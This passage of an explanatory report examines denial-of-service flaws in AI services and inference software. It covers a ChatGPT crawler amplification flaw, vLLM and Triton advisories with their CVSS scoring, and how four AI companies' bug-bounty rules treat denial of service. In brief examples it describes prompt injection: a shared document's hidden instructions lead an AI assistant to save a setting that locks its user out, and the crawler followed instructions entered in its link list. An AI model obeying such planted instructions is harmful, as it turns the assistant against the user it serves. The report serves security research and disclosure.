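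HackerOne's decision is the easiest to explain, because the flaw was in OpenAI's software and Cloudflare only ran the gateway in front of it. Flesch knew this but hoped Cloudflare would alert such a well-known customer. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, "informative" means that a report contains valid information but doesn't require action, and programmes often use it for reports outside their scope.

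### Publication and fix

Flesch published the advisory on GitHub on 10 January. He had found the flaw that month, so he can't have waited much more than a week. CyberInsider, however, reported "weeks of attempts". One Hacker News user thought a week was a short wait for a large company. In its 2024 programme rules, OpenAI promised a prompt first response but asked researchers to keep flaws confidential until it approved publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

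Early publication was risky because anyone could now learn how to misuse the crawler, and site owners could do little about it. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* (2025) advised them only to have good DDoS protection. Flesch says he put deliberate errors in the published code so that unskilled attackers couldn't simply copy it.

The advisory attracted attention after he mentioned it on Hacker News the following week. In that discussion, he wrote that OpenAI had disabled the interface. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports that he later added a note to the advisory saying his demonstration no longer worked. By 21 January, BeyondMachines had also noted a GitHub comment saying the flaw was fixed.

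Flesch credits Hacker News with the fix. According to CyberScoop, he said the companies ignored or dismissed him until news outlets covered the flaw. The timing makes it plausible that publicity prompted the fix, but OpenAI could also have been acting on one of his earlier reports without telling him.

### What others confirmed

Almost all public information about the flaw comes from Flesch. His published demonstration used 50 links to a single site. The four server log lines he reproduced show ChatGPT-User requesting each of two pages twice, from three addresses. He says the requests arrived within the same second, but the lines give only the date.

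The figure of 5,000 has less support. Flesch didn't publish a log of a test that size, and he wrote that he hadn't tested the limits because doing so might have harmed OpenAI. Another user asked where the number came from, but the thread contains no answer. The advisory says only "many thousands" of links.

News reports repeated his findings without reproducing them. SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025) said security experts agreed with him, but quoted only Elad Schulman, the head of an AI security company. Schulman's comments were about the general risks of chatbots and didn't mention any test of this flaw. One Hacker News user suspected something similar had recently hit one of their sites, but no one has published evidence of a real attack using the flaw.

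CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Microsoft for comment and printed no reply from either. BeyondMachines wrote that neither company had publicly acknowledged the problem. The strongest support for Flesch's account is therefore that OpenAI turned the interface off. Flesch argued that the shutdown proved the behaviour was unintended. It is good evidence that OpenAI saw some problem, but not that the amplification was as large as he said. He had also reported that the interface would follow written instructions entered in the list in place of a link, which could have been reason enough to disable it.

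### Who gave the flaw a score of 8.6

Flesch himself gave the flaw a severity score of 8.6 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, using a public calculator that is open to anyone. News reports repeated the score, and CyberScoop wrote that the flaw "was assigned" 8.6. According to the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, which maintains the standard, the main score usually comes from whoever maintains the flawed product, or from someone scoring on their behalf.

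Most of Flesch's ratings were straightforward. An attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet without special conditions, an account or a mistake by the victim. These ratings contribute 3.89 points to the score. He rated the effect on availability as high, with no effect on confidentiality or integrity.

He also marked the "scope" as changed, which means that the flaw harms something other than the component that contains it. FIRST calls the ability to measure such harm a key feature of the system, in a passage quoted on a mailing list run by MITRE (2016). With a flaw in OpenAI's software and harm to an unrelated website, this choice is easy to defend. It also raises the score. Under the formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, the calculation for an unchanged scope is

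6.42 × 0.56 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5,

where 0.56 is the value for a high effect on availability. With a changed scope it is

1.08 × (7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) + 3.89) = 8.51, which rounds up to 8.6,

leaving out a term too small to affect the result.

The rating for availability is more open to dispute. A flood that takes a small shop's website offline might barely slow down a large news site. If Flesch had rated the effect as low, the formula would have given 5.8, which is medium severity. CVSS scorers are supposed to assume the reasonable worst case, which supports his rating if the crawler really could send thousands of requests at once.

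The flaw has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, but that is little indication of how serious the flaw was. In a policy published ten months later, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it generally doesn't request CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers. OpenAI can repair such flaws without customers installing anything.

### An ordinary repair

Flesch recommended a strict limit on the number of links, a filter for duplicates and a rate limit, according to SiliconANGLE. Web developers routinely use all three measures, which work best together. A filter for duplicates would not stop someone from listing thousands of different pages on one site, and a limit on the list's length would not stop them from sending many short lists. Limiting how often the crawler visits any one site, across all users' requests, would address both problems.

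Such limits could affect honest users. Another Hacker News user pointed out that ChatGPT might consult hundreds of sites to answer a complicated question. A generous maximum would allow for this. The crawler could also work through a long list gradually, since a user can wait a few seconds for the titles of cited pages. OpenAI could also have stopped accepting lists from outside its own systems. One commenter asked why users could reach the interface at all, when the system that writes the answer should already have a record of the pages it cited.

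A developer in the same discussion made the fair point that outsiders often call a repair trivial without knowing how a company's systems fit together. OpenAI hasn't said whether it ever added the missing checks, but it removed the danger within days of the publicity by switching off one interface, and ChatGPT kept running.

The flaw was also confined to an identifiable part of the software, and a researcher could demonstrate it without flooding anyone else's site. Flesch directed the crawler at his own server and counted the requests. Fifty requests were enough to show that OpenAI neither combined the links nor spaced out the visits. It is much harder to test long answers on a commercial service without causing harm.

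### Possible reasons for the silence

The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI's reward rules caused the silence. Bitdefender reported that when OpenAI launched the programme in April 2023, it listed DDoS among the subjects it wouldn't reward. Flesch complained that companies "always act like they are not a problem" when researchers report such flaws, but he doesn't say that anyone at OpenAI or Bugcrowd cited an exclusion. His complaint about Bugcrowd was that its staff wouldn't run a short demonstration.

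Other explanations are possible. Flesch sent his reports in the first days of January and wondered whether staff were still on holiday. Another Hacker News user blamed the many weak reports that companies receive from people trying to build a reputation. In that user's view, security teams respond by hiring outside firms to screen reports, and these firms handle unusual cases badly.

OpenAI was also slow to follow up on at least one report unrelated to denial of service. The security company Tenable had found a way around ChatGPT's check for unsafe links. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) records that OpenAI acknowledged the report on 10 December 2024, the day it arrived, and added another person to the conversation on 3 January. Tenable then asked for updates five times by 4 March, and its timeline lists no reply. Unlike Flesch, Tenable did get a quick acknowledgement.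 OpenAI's November 2025 policy set a target of acknowledging reports within three business days.

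## Published denial-of-service flaws in the software that runs models

OpenAI could remove the crawler flaw by switching off an interface on its own servers, without describing the problem in public. A project whose software runs on other people's machines has to tell them about a flaw so that they install the fixed version. It usually publishes a security advisory, and many advisories also get a CVE number. The public record of flaws is therefore much fuller for inference software such as vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server than for commercial AI services.

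Denial-of-service flaws make up a large part of that record. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for vllm in pypi*, which gathers advisories from several databases, lists 21 entries for vLLM from about a month in autumn 2026. Sixteen describe crashes, hangs or exhausted memory, though two of these flaws might also allow worse attacks.

### Three flaws in vLLM

A web request begins with headers, which are lines of technical information such as the type of browser. According to *CVE-2025-48956* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, one request with an extremely large header could use up a vLLM server's memory and crash it. The sender didn't need an account or a prompt. The flaw scored 7.5 on the CVSS severity scale, a high rating. It affected every version from 0.1.0 until the project fixed it in version 0.10.1.1, in August 2025.

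The second flaw involved a setting that lets customers ask for several alternative answers to one prompt. vLLM checked that the number was at least one but set no maximum. OSV's *GHSA-3mwp-wvh9-7528*, which carries the project's advisory of April 2026, explains that when someone asked for an extremely large number, the server copied the request for each answer before putting any of the copies in the queue. It couldn't respond to anyone else while copying, and the copies filled its main memory until the operating system shut vLLM down. Fair scheduling would not have helped, because the copying happened before the scheduler was involved. The flaw was rated moderate, with a score of 6.5.

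Version 0.19.0 of vLLM limited how many answers a single request can ask for. vLLM's *Security*, a guide for people who run the software, gives the limit as 16,384 and says operators of public services should consider a much lower one, such as 64 or 128. The flaw had existed since version 0.1.0, which came out in June 2023. The advisory doesn't say when it was reported, so we can't tell how long the repair took.

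The repair may have been incomplete. In *Submit #814645*, a report to the flaw database VulDB, Zyz3366 (2026) tested version 0.19.0 and found that values within the new limit, combined with another permitted setting, could still severely disrupt other customers' requests. VulDB accepted the report after 28 days. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) gives the resulting entry a score of 5.5 and rates the effect on availability as low, a milder assessment than Zyz3366's. Other vLLM repairs have also left gaps. For example, Ecosyste.ms lists an advisory from late summer about a way around the fix for a 2025 flaw.

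The third flaw could be triggered by requests that were each valid. Some operators speed up their servers with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them. According to the advisory, reproduced in NixOS's *vLLM*, certain combinations of ordinary requests could make the checking step produce a token number just past the end of the model's vocabulary. vLLM passed this invalid number on, causing an error on the graphics processor that crashed the worker process all customers shared. Unfinished answers were lost, and nobody could get new ones until the worker restarted. The flaw scored 7.5, and version 0.24.0 fixed it.

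Triton has had similar problems. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes how Triton failed to check incoming data properly, which let anyone trigger an error that the program didn't handle. NVIDIA issued an update. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another flaw, in how Triton handled highly compressed data, which can expand enormously when the server unpacks it. According to vLLM's guide, a few hundred bytes of one kind of input can expand to hundreds of gibibytes. vLLM now checks the declared size first and by default refuses anything above 2 gibibytes.

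### Why a crash can score 7.5

CVSS rates a flaw's effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, as none, low or high. For availability, high generally means that the attacker can deny all access to the affected software, or that the loss has serious direct consequences. Low means slower service or interruptions. The formula turns these ratings into numbers (0, 0.22 or 0.56) and combines them:

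impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)),

where C, I and A are the values for the three aims. A flaw that only crashes a server has C = 0, I = 0 and A = 0.56, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The formula treats the three aims alike, so a flaw that exposed all of a server's data without changing any of it or interrupting the service would also get 3.60.

The rest of the score depends on how easy the attack is. The header flaw was as easy to exploit as ChatGPT's crawler flaw, so it gets the same 3.89 points, for a total of 7.5. High severity starts at 7.0. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24264* (2026) shows the same two components for Triton's compressed-data flaw. If that flaw had also given the attacker full control over data, with all three effects rated high, it would have scored 9.8.

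The table gives the scores for a flaw that affects only availability and is otherwise equally easy to exploit.

| Effect on availability | No account needed | Ordinary account needed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Low | 5.3 | 4.3 |

The multiple-answers flaw was rated only moderate because its score is based on an attacker who has an account with basic access. However, the advisory's text describes the attacker as "unauthenticated", which would have made the score 7.5.

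Some newer entries use CVSS 4.0, whose scores aren't directly comparable with those from earlier versions. Two of these, both listed by NixOS, show how much the account requirement can affect a score. The first flaw is in a feature that lets customers set a pattern for the model's output to follow. It scored 8.7 because certain patterns take so long to process that one worker hangs indefinitely. The second flaw crashes the entire server but scored 7.1 because the attacker needs permission to send requests. Both are rated high for availability impact, so the scores don't reflect the difference between losing one worker and losing the whole server.

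The main score also doesn't reflect how many people use a server or how badly an outage would affect them, so a flaw starts with the same score on a hospital's chatbot as on a student's test machine. Operators can adjust the score by stating how much they depend on availability, but the NixOS entries leave that field blank.

Scorers can also disagree about what has become unavailable. Red Hat, which includes vLLM in its products, assigns its own severity ratings. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48956* rates the header flaw above moderate because one request from a stranger could bring down the whole service and someone might have to step in to restore it. However, Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48944* rates another vLLM crash as moderate because it "does not impact system availability". The application failed, but the operating system kept running. That difference matters to an administrator who has to restart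 the machine, but customers would see an outage either way.

### How vLLM decides what counts

vLLM's *Security Policy* treats denial of service as a vulnerability. It normally belongs in the moderate category, for flaws that disrupt service but have limited impact and don't allow an attacker to run code or steal data. The team can choose a different rating after considering past issues, common default settings and how people use the software. It published the flaw with output patterns as high, for example. The policy's critical category also mentions availability but generally starts at a score of 9.0. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that affects only availability can't score above 8.6, even when it harms another system.

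A team of vLLM maintainers decides which reports to confirm. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* names four people to contact and says the team works with the finder on the analysis, repair and advisory. The policy gives no explicit test for distinguishing a denial-of-service flaw from ordinary heavy use. For instance, it is unclear whether the team would count Fill and Squeeze as a flaw, since that attack on vLLM's shared memory uses the scheduler's normal rules.

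The policy does refer to the security guide, which describes what operators are responsible for securing. An operator can require an API key, but the key protects only some of the server's functions. Anyone who can reach the server can still use the others, including controls that pause the model or cancel requests in progress. According to the guide, pausing the model causes a denial of service, and operators should block outside access to these controls. A report that outsiders can pause an exposed server would therefore describe documented behaviour. By contrast, the three flaws above were failures in handling requests that vLLM was supposed to accept or reject safely.

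The project also normally fixes moderate flaws in the open, arguing that this speeds up review and adoption. For critical and high-severity flaws, it prepares the fix in private and gives selected organisations advance notice. It can make exceptions for moderate flaws, for example if someone is already exploiting one. A public fix can show attackers what is wrong before operators have a repaired release to install. The project seems to have added the rule on public fixes fairly recently, because an older copy of the policy, rxho/vllm's *Security Policy*, has the same severity categories but doesn't mention them.

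### Rewards for finding them

At least one reward programme has paid for a denial-of-service flaw in vLLM. In December 2024, huntr, a reward platform for AI software, paid $750 for a flaw it rated high severity, which let attackers deny service through requests to two of vLLM's functions, according to its page *vllm-project / vllm*. That month it also paid $1,500 for each of three critical flaws that let attackers run their own code on a server.

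Those payments seem to have stopped. The page now lists $0 at every severity level. It shows no payment for a code-execution flaw from early 2026, although huntr accepted the report and the flaw received a CVE number. The listed reward for taking over a vLLM server is therefore also $0, so huntr isn't singling out denial of service. The vLLM project's own policy doesn't mention payment.

Researchers kept submitting reports anyway. The page lists 21 dated between January and March 2026, of which huntr had accepted only the one about code execution. It had marked most of the others as not applicable, duplicate or spam. Three reports concerned the same unprotected control for changing the server's capacity, which the security guide warns about. huntr marked one as not applicable and the other two as duplicates with high severity. The page doesn't explain the difference, so it gives researchers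 little guidance on which reports qualify.

The Zero Day Initiative, which published the Triton advisory in February, buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. The advisory suggests that the initiative will consider some flaws that only cause denial of service. But its own staff also find flaws, so the advisory does not show that it paid for this one.

### Crashing a private copy

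Anyone can download vLLM, run it with a small open model and try to crash it without permission from an AI company. Zyz3366 used a single H100 processor, which rents for a few dollars an hour. A researcher can send requests from several simulated customers, watch the memory fill up and repeat the test after a repair. Even a full-scale test puts only the researcher's own server at risk, unlike Flesch's tests of ChatGPT's crawler.

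Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group found a flaw in how vLLM handles text for models that also accept images. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* includes their demonstration, which sends a request to a server on the same machine. The request failed, and the server's logs showed the cause. In some setups, the worker process also stopped, leaving the server with less capacity until someone restarted it. A customer testing a commercial service would have seen only an error message and couldn't have told whether anything had crashed.

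A private copy doesn't include the defences a provider puts around its servers. vLLM's guide advises operators to place the software behind a proxy, a separate server that receives requests first. The proxy can limit how often customers send requests, check the contents of each request and pass on only the kinds the service needs. It might reject an enormous header or a request for millions of answers before it reached vLLM. An attack using the speculative-decoding flaw would be harder to block, because each request looked normal by itself.

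Providers also have more than one server, so if a request crashes one, the others can keep working while it restarts. A flaw that completely stops a private copy might only briefly reduce the capacity of a large service. But an attacker could send the same request again. With 1,000 vulnerable servers and no effective filter, stopping them all would take at least 1,000 crashing requests, and more as servers restarted, which is still far fewer requests than in a traffic flood. Some services automatically retry a failed request on another server, so one request could crash several in turn.

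The results of a private test also apply to a provider only if it runs the same software. Companies that use vLLM may have changed it, turned off the affected feature or already installed the fix. Researchers can't download the complete systems behind ChatGPT or Claude, so they would need the companies' help to test them privately. Whether private testing can address providers' concerns about denial-of-service research therefore depends partly on what the providers make available.

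## What four companies' reward rules say about denial of service

Researchers can test vLLM on their own machines and report a crash under a policy that treats denial of service as a vulnerability. For a hosted service such as Claude or Gemini, they depend on the provider's rules, which have to cover whether researchers may test for denial of service, whether the company will read a report about it, and whether it will pay. The answers can differ. For example, a customer might notice during ordinary work that one unusual file makes a chatbot fail for their whole team. The customer hasn't run a forbidden test, and the company may well want to know, but it may still pay nothing.

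Anthropic published the current rules of its public reward programme in May 2026, and Microsoft last revised its *Copilot Bounty Program* in October 2026. The rules below for OpenAI's security programme date from July 2024, and Google's general rules date from February 2025, so either company may have changed details since. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate Google programme for AI products in October 2025.

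| | May researchers test? | Will the company read a report? | Will it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No DoS attacks or heavy automated traffic | Yes, if the researcher acted in good faith | Normally not, at Anthropic's discretion |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Not in ways that harm availability | Yes, case by case | Typically not |
| OpenAI | Not in ways that disrupt systems | Yes | The rules don't name DoS, so it depends on the severity rating |
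| Google (general rules) | No DoS attempts | Yes, if the report is technical | Unlikely, because rewards are for confidentiality and integrity |
| Google (AI programme) | Probably only on the researcher's own accounts | Yes, if the researcher has verified the flaw | Yes, for lasting cross-user DoS |

### Permission to test

Anthropic presumes that researchers are acting in good faith if they accept a list of conditions. One condition forbids disrupting its systems or any customer's experience, including by "initiating denial of service attacks" or using tools that generate a lot of traffic. Its safe harbour protects people who make a good-faith effort to follow these guidelines. A researcher who deliberately overloaded Claude would lose the presumption of good faith and probably the safe harbour protection.

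The rules are less clear about accidents. A researcher might send one malformed request, expecting an error message, and crash a server. Anthropic could still decide that the researcher acted in good faith, because it reserves that judgement for itself, but the researcher can't count on it. Anthropic gives an e-mail address for people who want to ask beforehand whether their research fits the rules.

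OpenAI's 2024 rules don't mention denial of service by name, but they forbid "disrupting systems" or harming the user experience, which a successful attack would do. Microsoft asks Copilot testers to follow its separate rules of engagement to avoid harming customer data, privacy or availability. Google is the most direct and asks researchers not to attempt denial-of-service attacks. It discourages tools that automatically produce heavy traffic but doesn't ban them, a slightly milder position than Anthropic's.

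Two of the companies also want researchers to identify themselves. Anthropic requires them to register with an address from HackerOne, which hosts its programme, and to add their HackerOne name to each request. Microsoft asks them to include "MSOBB" in the name of their test account where possible. These labels could help a security team tell a researcher from an attacker, but they don't give the researcher permission to slow the service down.

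None of the rules sets a number of requests at which testing becomes an attack. This hardly matters for floods, which are obviously forbidden, but it matters more for resource-exhaustion attacks, which use few requests. A paying customer can send a model one hard puzzle and count the tokens in the answer without any obvious disruption, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested commercial models. A customer who sends enough puzzles to see whether other people's answers slow down is trying to cause what the rules forbid. Researchers can therefore measure how much work a prompt causes within the rules, but they need the company's agreement to measure its effect on other customers.

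### Whether anyone reads the report

Anthropic promises to take all good-faith reports seriously, evaluate them promptly and acknowledge them within three business days. Since the 2026 programme excludes denial of service only from rewards, these promises appear to cover DoS reports too. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded DoS attacks from the policy altogether, again subject to Anthropic's discretion, so someone who reported one couldn't be sure that the promises applied. The two lists of exclusions are otherwise very similar, and Anthropic doesn't explain the change.

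Anthropic requires reports to include a working proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw is real, but asks researchers not to exploit the flaw further than necessary. Both requirements are easy to meet when a small demonstration is enough. Flesch, for example, needed only 50 links and his own website to show how ChatGPT's crawler behaved. But if a flaw crashes a server that many customers share, even the smallest convincing demonstration may cause an outage.

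Microsoft writes that it is "happy to receive and review every submission on a case-by-case basis", including the excluded types. Researchers who get no money may still receive public credit if their report leads to a fix. Microsoft made the same promises in a programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into its office software. That programme ran from February to March 2026 for participants in a hacking event. Reviewers may still misunderstand a report, as Flesch found when Microsoft closed his reports about the crawler.

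Microsoft and OpenAI could both turn away the same report. Microsoft tells researchers to send flaws in OpenAI's model directly to OpenAI. OpenAI's 2024 rules exclude problems with the content of prompts and responses unless they also have a directly verifiable security impact. If a researcher found a prompt that made Copilot reason for far too long, Microsoft could regard this as a flaw in the model and refer the researcher to OpenAI. OpenAI could then reject the report because the researcher hadn't shown any effect on the service. The researcher couldn't show such an effect without risking the disruption that both companies forbid.

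OpenAI's other policies give more reason to think that someone there would read a report about denial of service. Its disclosure page invites people to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" of any kind. Its November 2025 policy on CVE numbers covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, and OpenAI promises there that its security team will investigate reports. OpenAI also reports flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* gives denial of service as an example of the security impact that these reports describe, so the company evidently expects other developers to take such reports seriously.

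Google promises in its general rules that security engineers will assess each report, but even a large company can run short of people to do this. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its reward programme for open-source software. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that automated submissions had risen sharply and that Google considered many of them invalid. The pause didn't affect the AI programme. Automated reports are a problem for other companies too, and Anthropic warns that it may close false or theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI as "Not Applicable".

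### Who gets paid

Anthropic lists "denial of service attacks" among the types of flaw it excludes from rewards, "subject to Anthropic's discretion". It could therefore pay for an exceptional report, but researchers aren't entitled to payment. The list also includes weak rate limits on parts of the service that don't require users to sign in, but not weak rate limits for signed-in customers. A flaw that let a customer use far more than their token allowance might therefore qualify for a reward, unless Anthropic classed it as denial of service.

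Microsoft likewise lists DoS attacks among the problems that "typically do not earn bounty awards". For other flaws in Copilot, it pays between $100 and $30,000, and occasionally more. Its reward table lists 14 types of flaw, but not denial of service. However, many of these types describe what is wrong with the software rather than the effect, so a flaw of a listed type can also cause denial of service. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for "improper input validation", which means failing to check incoming data properly. That kind of mistake caused the Triton crash that the Zero Day Initiative published, and a missing upper limit caused the vLLM flaw with multiple answers.

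A researcher probably can't get around the exclusion by labelling a denial-of-service flaw as something else, since Microsoft reserves the right to reject reports in an excluded category "even if otherwise eligible for a bounty". The researcher would have a much stronger case if the flaw also exposed another customer's data, because Microsoft could pay for the exposure. A rejected report may also still qualify under the separate Standard Award Policy. Microsoft excluded "Denial of Service issues" from the Microsoft 365 event but excludes "Denial-of-Service (DoS) attacks" from the Copilot programme. "Issues" more clearly includes a programming error that nobody has yet used in an attack, though Microsoft may not intend any difference.

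OpenAI's position on payment is the hardest to determine. Its July 2024 rules don't contain the DDoS exclusion that Bitdefender reported in 2023. Under these rules, most findings get their initial priority from a standard Bugcrowd list, and OpenAI can then raise or lower it based on an attack's likelihood and impact. Findings in the lowest class, "informational", earned nothing, while others usually earned between $200 and $6,500, with a maximum of $20,000. A DoS flaw could therefore have earned a reward if OpenAI rated it highly enough, but the rules don't guarantee one.

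In March 2026, OpenAI started another reward programme, for safety and abuse problems. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of ways to bypass its controls against automation, manipulate the signals it uses to decide whether to trust an account, or evade a ban. These controls matter for denial of service because an attacker may need many accounts to get around OpenAI's rate limits. A researcher who finds a way to open many accounts undetected could earn a reward without slowing the service down.

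The new programme may also reward other flaws, case by case, if they directly harm users and OpenAI can take specific steps to fix them. The crawler flaw would arguably have met the second condition, since OpenAI could have limited the number of links, but the harm fell on the owners of other websites rather than on OpenAI's users. According to SecurityWeek, the programme follows the security programme's rules with several additions, so it is unlikely to permit disruptive tests. OpenAI can also move reports between the two programmes, so it matters less which one a researcher chooses.

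Google's general programme rewards problems that substantially affect "the confidentiality or integrity of user data", a criterion that omits availability. Google's list of common reports that don't earn money doesn't mention denial of service either. The rules therefore give no stated basis for rewarding a pure DoS flaw, though they don't explicitly exclude one. The reward panel has complete discretion over payment. The standard reward for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's most sensitive systems is $101,010.

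### Google's category for cross-user denial of service

Google's AI programme pays for one kind of denial of service, "Cross-user Denial of Service", which is a flaw that lets one user block another user's access to a product or feature. The attack must be persistent, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains that interaction with a language model or other generative system must also be an integral part of the flaw. Suppose someone shares a document containing hidden instructions, and the victim's AI assistant reads them and saves a setting that makes it keep failing even after the victim closes the document. This could qualify. A mistake in an ordinary sign-in form that locked the victim out of the assistant wouldn't count as an AI flaw.

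Most of the attacks in the earlier sections would probably not qualify either. A traffic flood stops blocking people when the traffic stops. Fill and Squeeze delays other users by filling shared memory, but the memory is free again once the attacker's requests end. A prompt that makes a model reason for too long mainly uses up the sender's own allowance, unless the service is short of capacity. A request that crashes a server is a borderline case. Customers might have to wait for someone to restart it, but an automatic restart could end the outage within minutes.

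Researchers can look for cross-user flaws without disturbing strangers. Under Google's general rules, researchers should target only their own accounts. If the same applies in the AI programme, a researcher can open two accounts, use one to attack the other, and check whether the second still works the next day. This also helps the researcher verify the flaw before reporting it, as Google requires. A test of shared processors can't be confined to the researcher's own accounts, because the researcher can't choose which other customers use them.

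*Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) lists $100 as the lowest reward in Google's table, for cross-user denial of service in "standard" products. The programme divides products into three tiers. Flagship products include Gemini Apps, the AI features in Google Search and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail. Standard products include AI Studio (a developer tool) and Jules (a coding agent). The remaining AI features form the third tier.

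The highest base reward, $20,000, is for "rogue actions" in a flagship product, in which an attack changes a victim's account or data. For rogue actions in standard products, Google pays up to $15,000, which is 150 times the $100 it pays for cross-user denial of service in the same tier. Google can increase any reward for the quality and novelty of the report. In the general programme, an exceptional report earns one and a half times the usual amount. The same multiplier would raise $20,000 to $30,000, the maximum that Google advertises for the AI programme, and $100 to $150.

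For comparison with the $100, Google's general rules offer between $100 and $500 for pointing out incorrect documentation that could lead users into an insecure set-up. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only event in Tokyo, devoted to AI flaws, produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 per report. Few people would spend days looking for a flaw that pays $100, though someone who found one while looking for something else would have a reason to report it.

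The size of the reward may depend heavily on how Google classifies the flaw. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, a change to someone's account or data counts as a rogue action only if it clearly affects security. A lasting lockout often involves some change. In the shared document example, the attack altered a saved setting, which locked the victim out. A single panel now reviews all the AI rewards, and SecurityWeek quotes Google's promise to pay the highest amount possible across its security and abuse tables. A researcher could therefore ask the panel to treat the altered setting as a rogue action. The panel would have to decide whether the change clearly affected security in some way beyond the lost access.

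Google staff described the programme's priorities at DEF CON 34, a security conference in 2026. Their summary, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo's *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, gives the theft of sensitive data and rogue actions as examples of what the programme covers, but doesn't mention denial of service. The rewards suggest the same order of importance, because Google pays far less for a lasting lockout than for rogue actions or the theft of sensitive data.

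### The reasons the companies give

Google gives the clearest reason for restricting tests, asking researchers not to attempt DoS attacks "out of concern for the availability of our services to all users". Microsoft lists availability among the purposes of its rules of engagement. OpenAI says its rules, including the one against disruption, help it distinguish good-faith hacking from malicious attacks. Anthropic includes denial of service among the harmful activities researchers must avoid and doesn't explain why, though it is obviously concerned about its customers.

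None of the four companies explains why denial of service should earn little or nothing. Anthropic's list of unrewarded flaws has no commentary. Microsoft puts denial of service under the heading "out-of-scope vulnerability types", which only restates the rule. Google says it wants the AI programme to focus researchers on "the most impactful AI issues", which might explain the small reward for cross-user denial of service, but Google doesn't make that connection.

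The companies explain other exclusions more fully. OpenAI doesn't reward jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safety rules, because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google also considers a reward programme the wrong format for problems with what a model writes, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Neither explanation mentions denial of service, and neither would apply to a flaw like the missing limit in vLLM, which developers could fix with a few lines of code.

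Google usually doesn't pay for flaws that let one website sign a visitor out of another, which is a much smaller loss of access than denial of service. It explains in its general rules that no single website can prevent this because of the design of cookies, the small files that browsers use to keep people signed in. A report of such a flaw would therefore be of little use to Google. For denial of service, Google explains only why researchers shouldn't carry out an attack, not why it wouldn't pay someone who found the flaw without one.

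## The reasons for excluding denial of service, and how well they hold

Reward programmes for ordinary websites gave denial of service special treatment years before Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google did. Most of the published reasons for this come from reward platforms, public bodies and other software companies. The four AI companies may share these reasons, but they haven't said so.

### How the exclusion became standard

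By 2019 quite a few reward programmes refused all DoS reports, according to Kettle's *Responsible denial of service with web cache poisoning*. Kettle is director of research at PortSwigger, which sells tools for testing websites. He traces the poor reputation of DoS flaws to a time when amateurs could knock most sites offline with simple tools. People also confuse these flaws with DDoS attacks, which he considers almost impossible to prevent completely.

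HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's programme, gives its customers a ready-made list, *Core Ineligible Findings*, of reports that normally earn nothing. The list puts DoS under "vulnerabilities that may require hazardous testing", alongside phishing and attacks on buildings. Researchers must never attempt such tests without explicit permission. The list also excludes self-DoS, in which people block only their own access, and most reports about rate limits. A company that wants any of these reports can say so on its programme page.

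The heading gives a reason to forbid the test, but HackerOne's list also excludes the report, even if the researcher found the flaw by accident. The only exceptions are rare cases with a clear security impact. In its *Detailed Platform Standards*, HackerOne asks companies to explain any departure from its general standards. A company that follows the usual exclusions has nothing to explain, which may be one reason Anthropic's list has no commentary.

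Bugcrowd, which ran OpenAI's programme, rates DoS flaws like any others, from P1 (most severe) to P5. In the March 2025 version of its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy*, a DoS flaw in an application gets P2 if it is easy to exploit or has a critical impact, and P3 if it is somewhat harder to exploit or less damaging. Only certain crashes of phone apps get P5. Bugcrowd had revised the scheme to version 1.18 by March 2026, according to its *VRT Update (1.18)* (2026). OpenAI's 2024 rules took most initial ratings from Bugcrowd's list, so a serious DoS flaw in ChatGPT's software would probably have started well above P5, the class that earned nothing.

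Public bodies mostly restrict denial-of-service tests rather than reports of denial-of-service flaws. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, a model policy for US government agencies, doesn't authorise network denial-of-service tests or any other test that impairs access to a system. Under the template, researchers should still report any "real or potential security issue" as soon as possible, with no exception for denial of service.

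CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners later published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide for software makers and online services. It lists DoS attacks among the activities a company may prohibit. It also recommends the widest possible scope for testing, because arbitrary limits don't restrain real attackers.

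### What US law forbids

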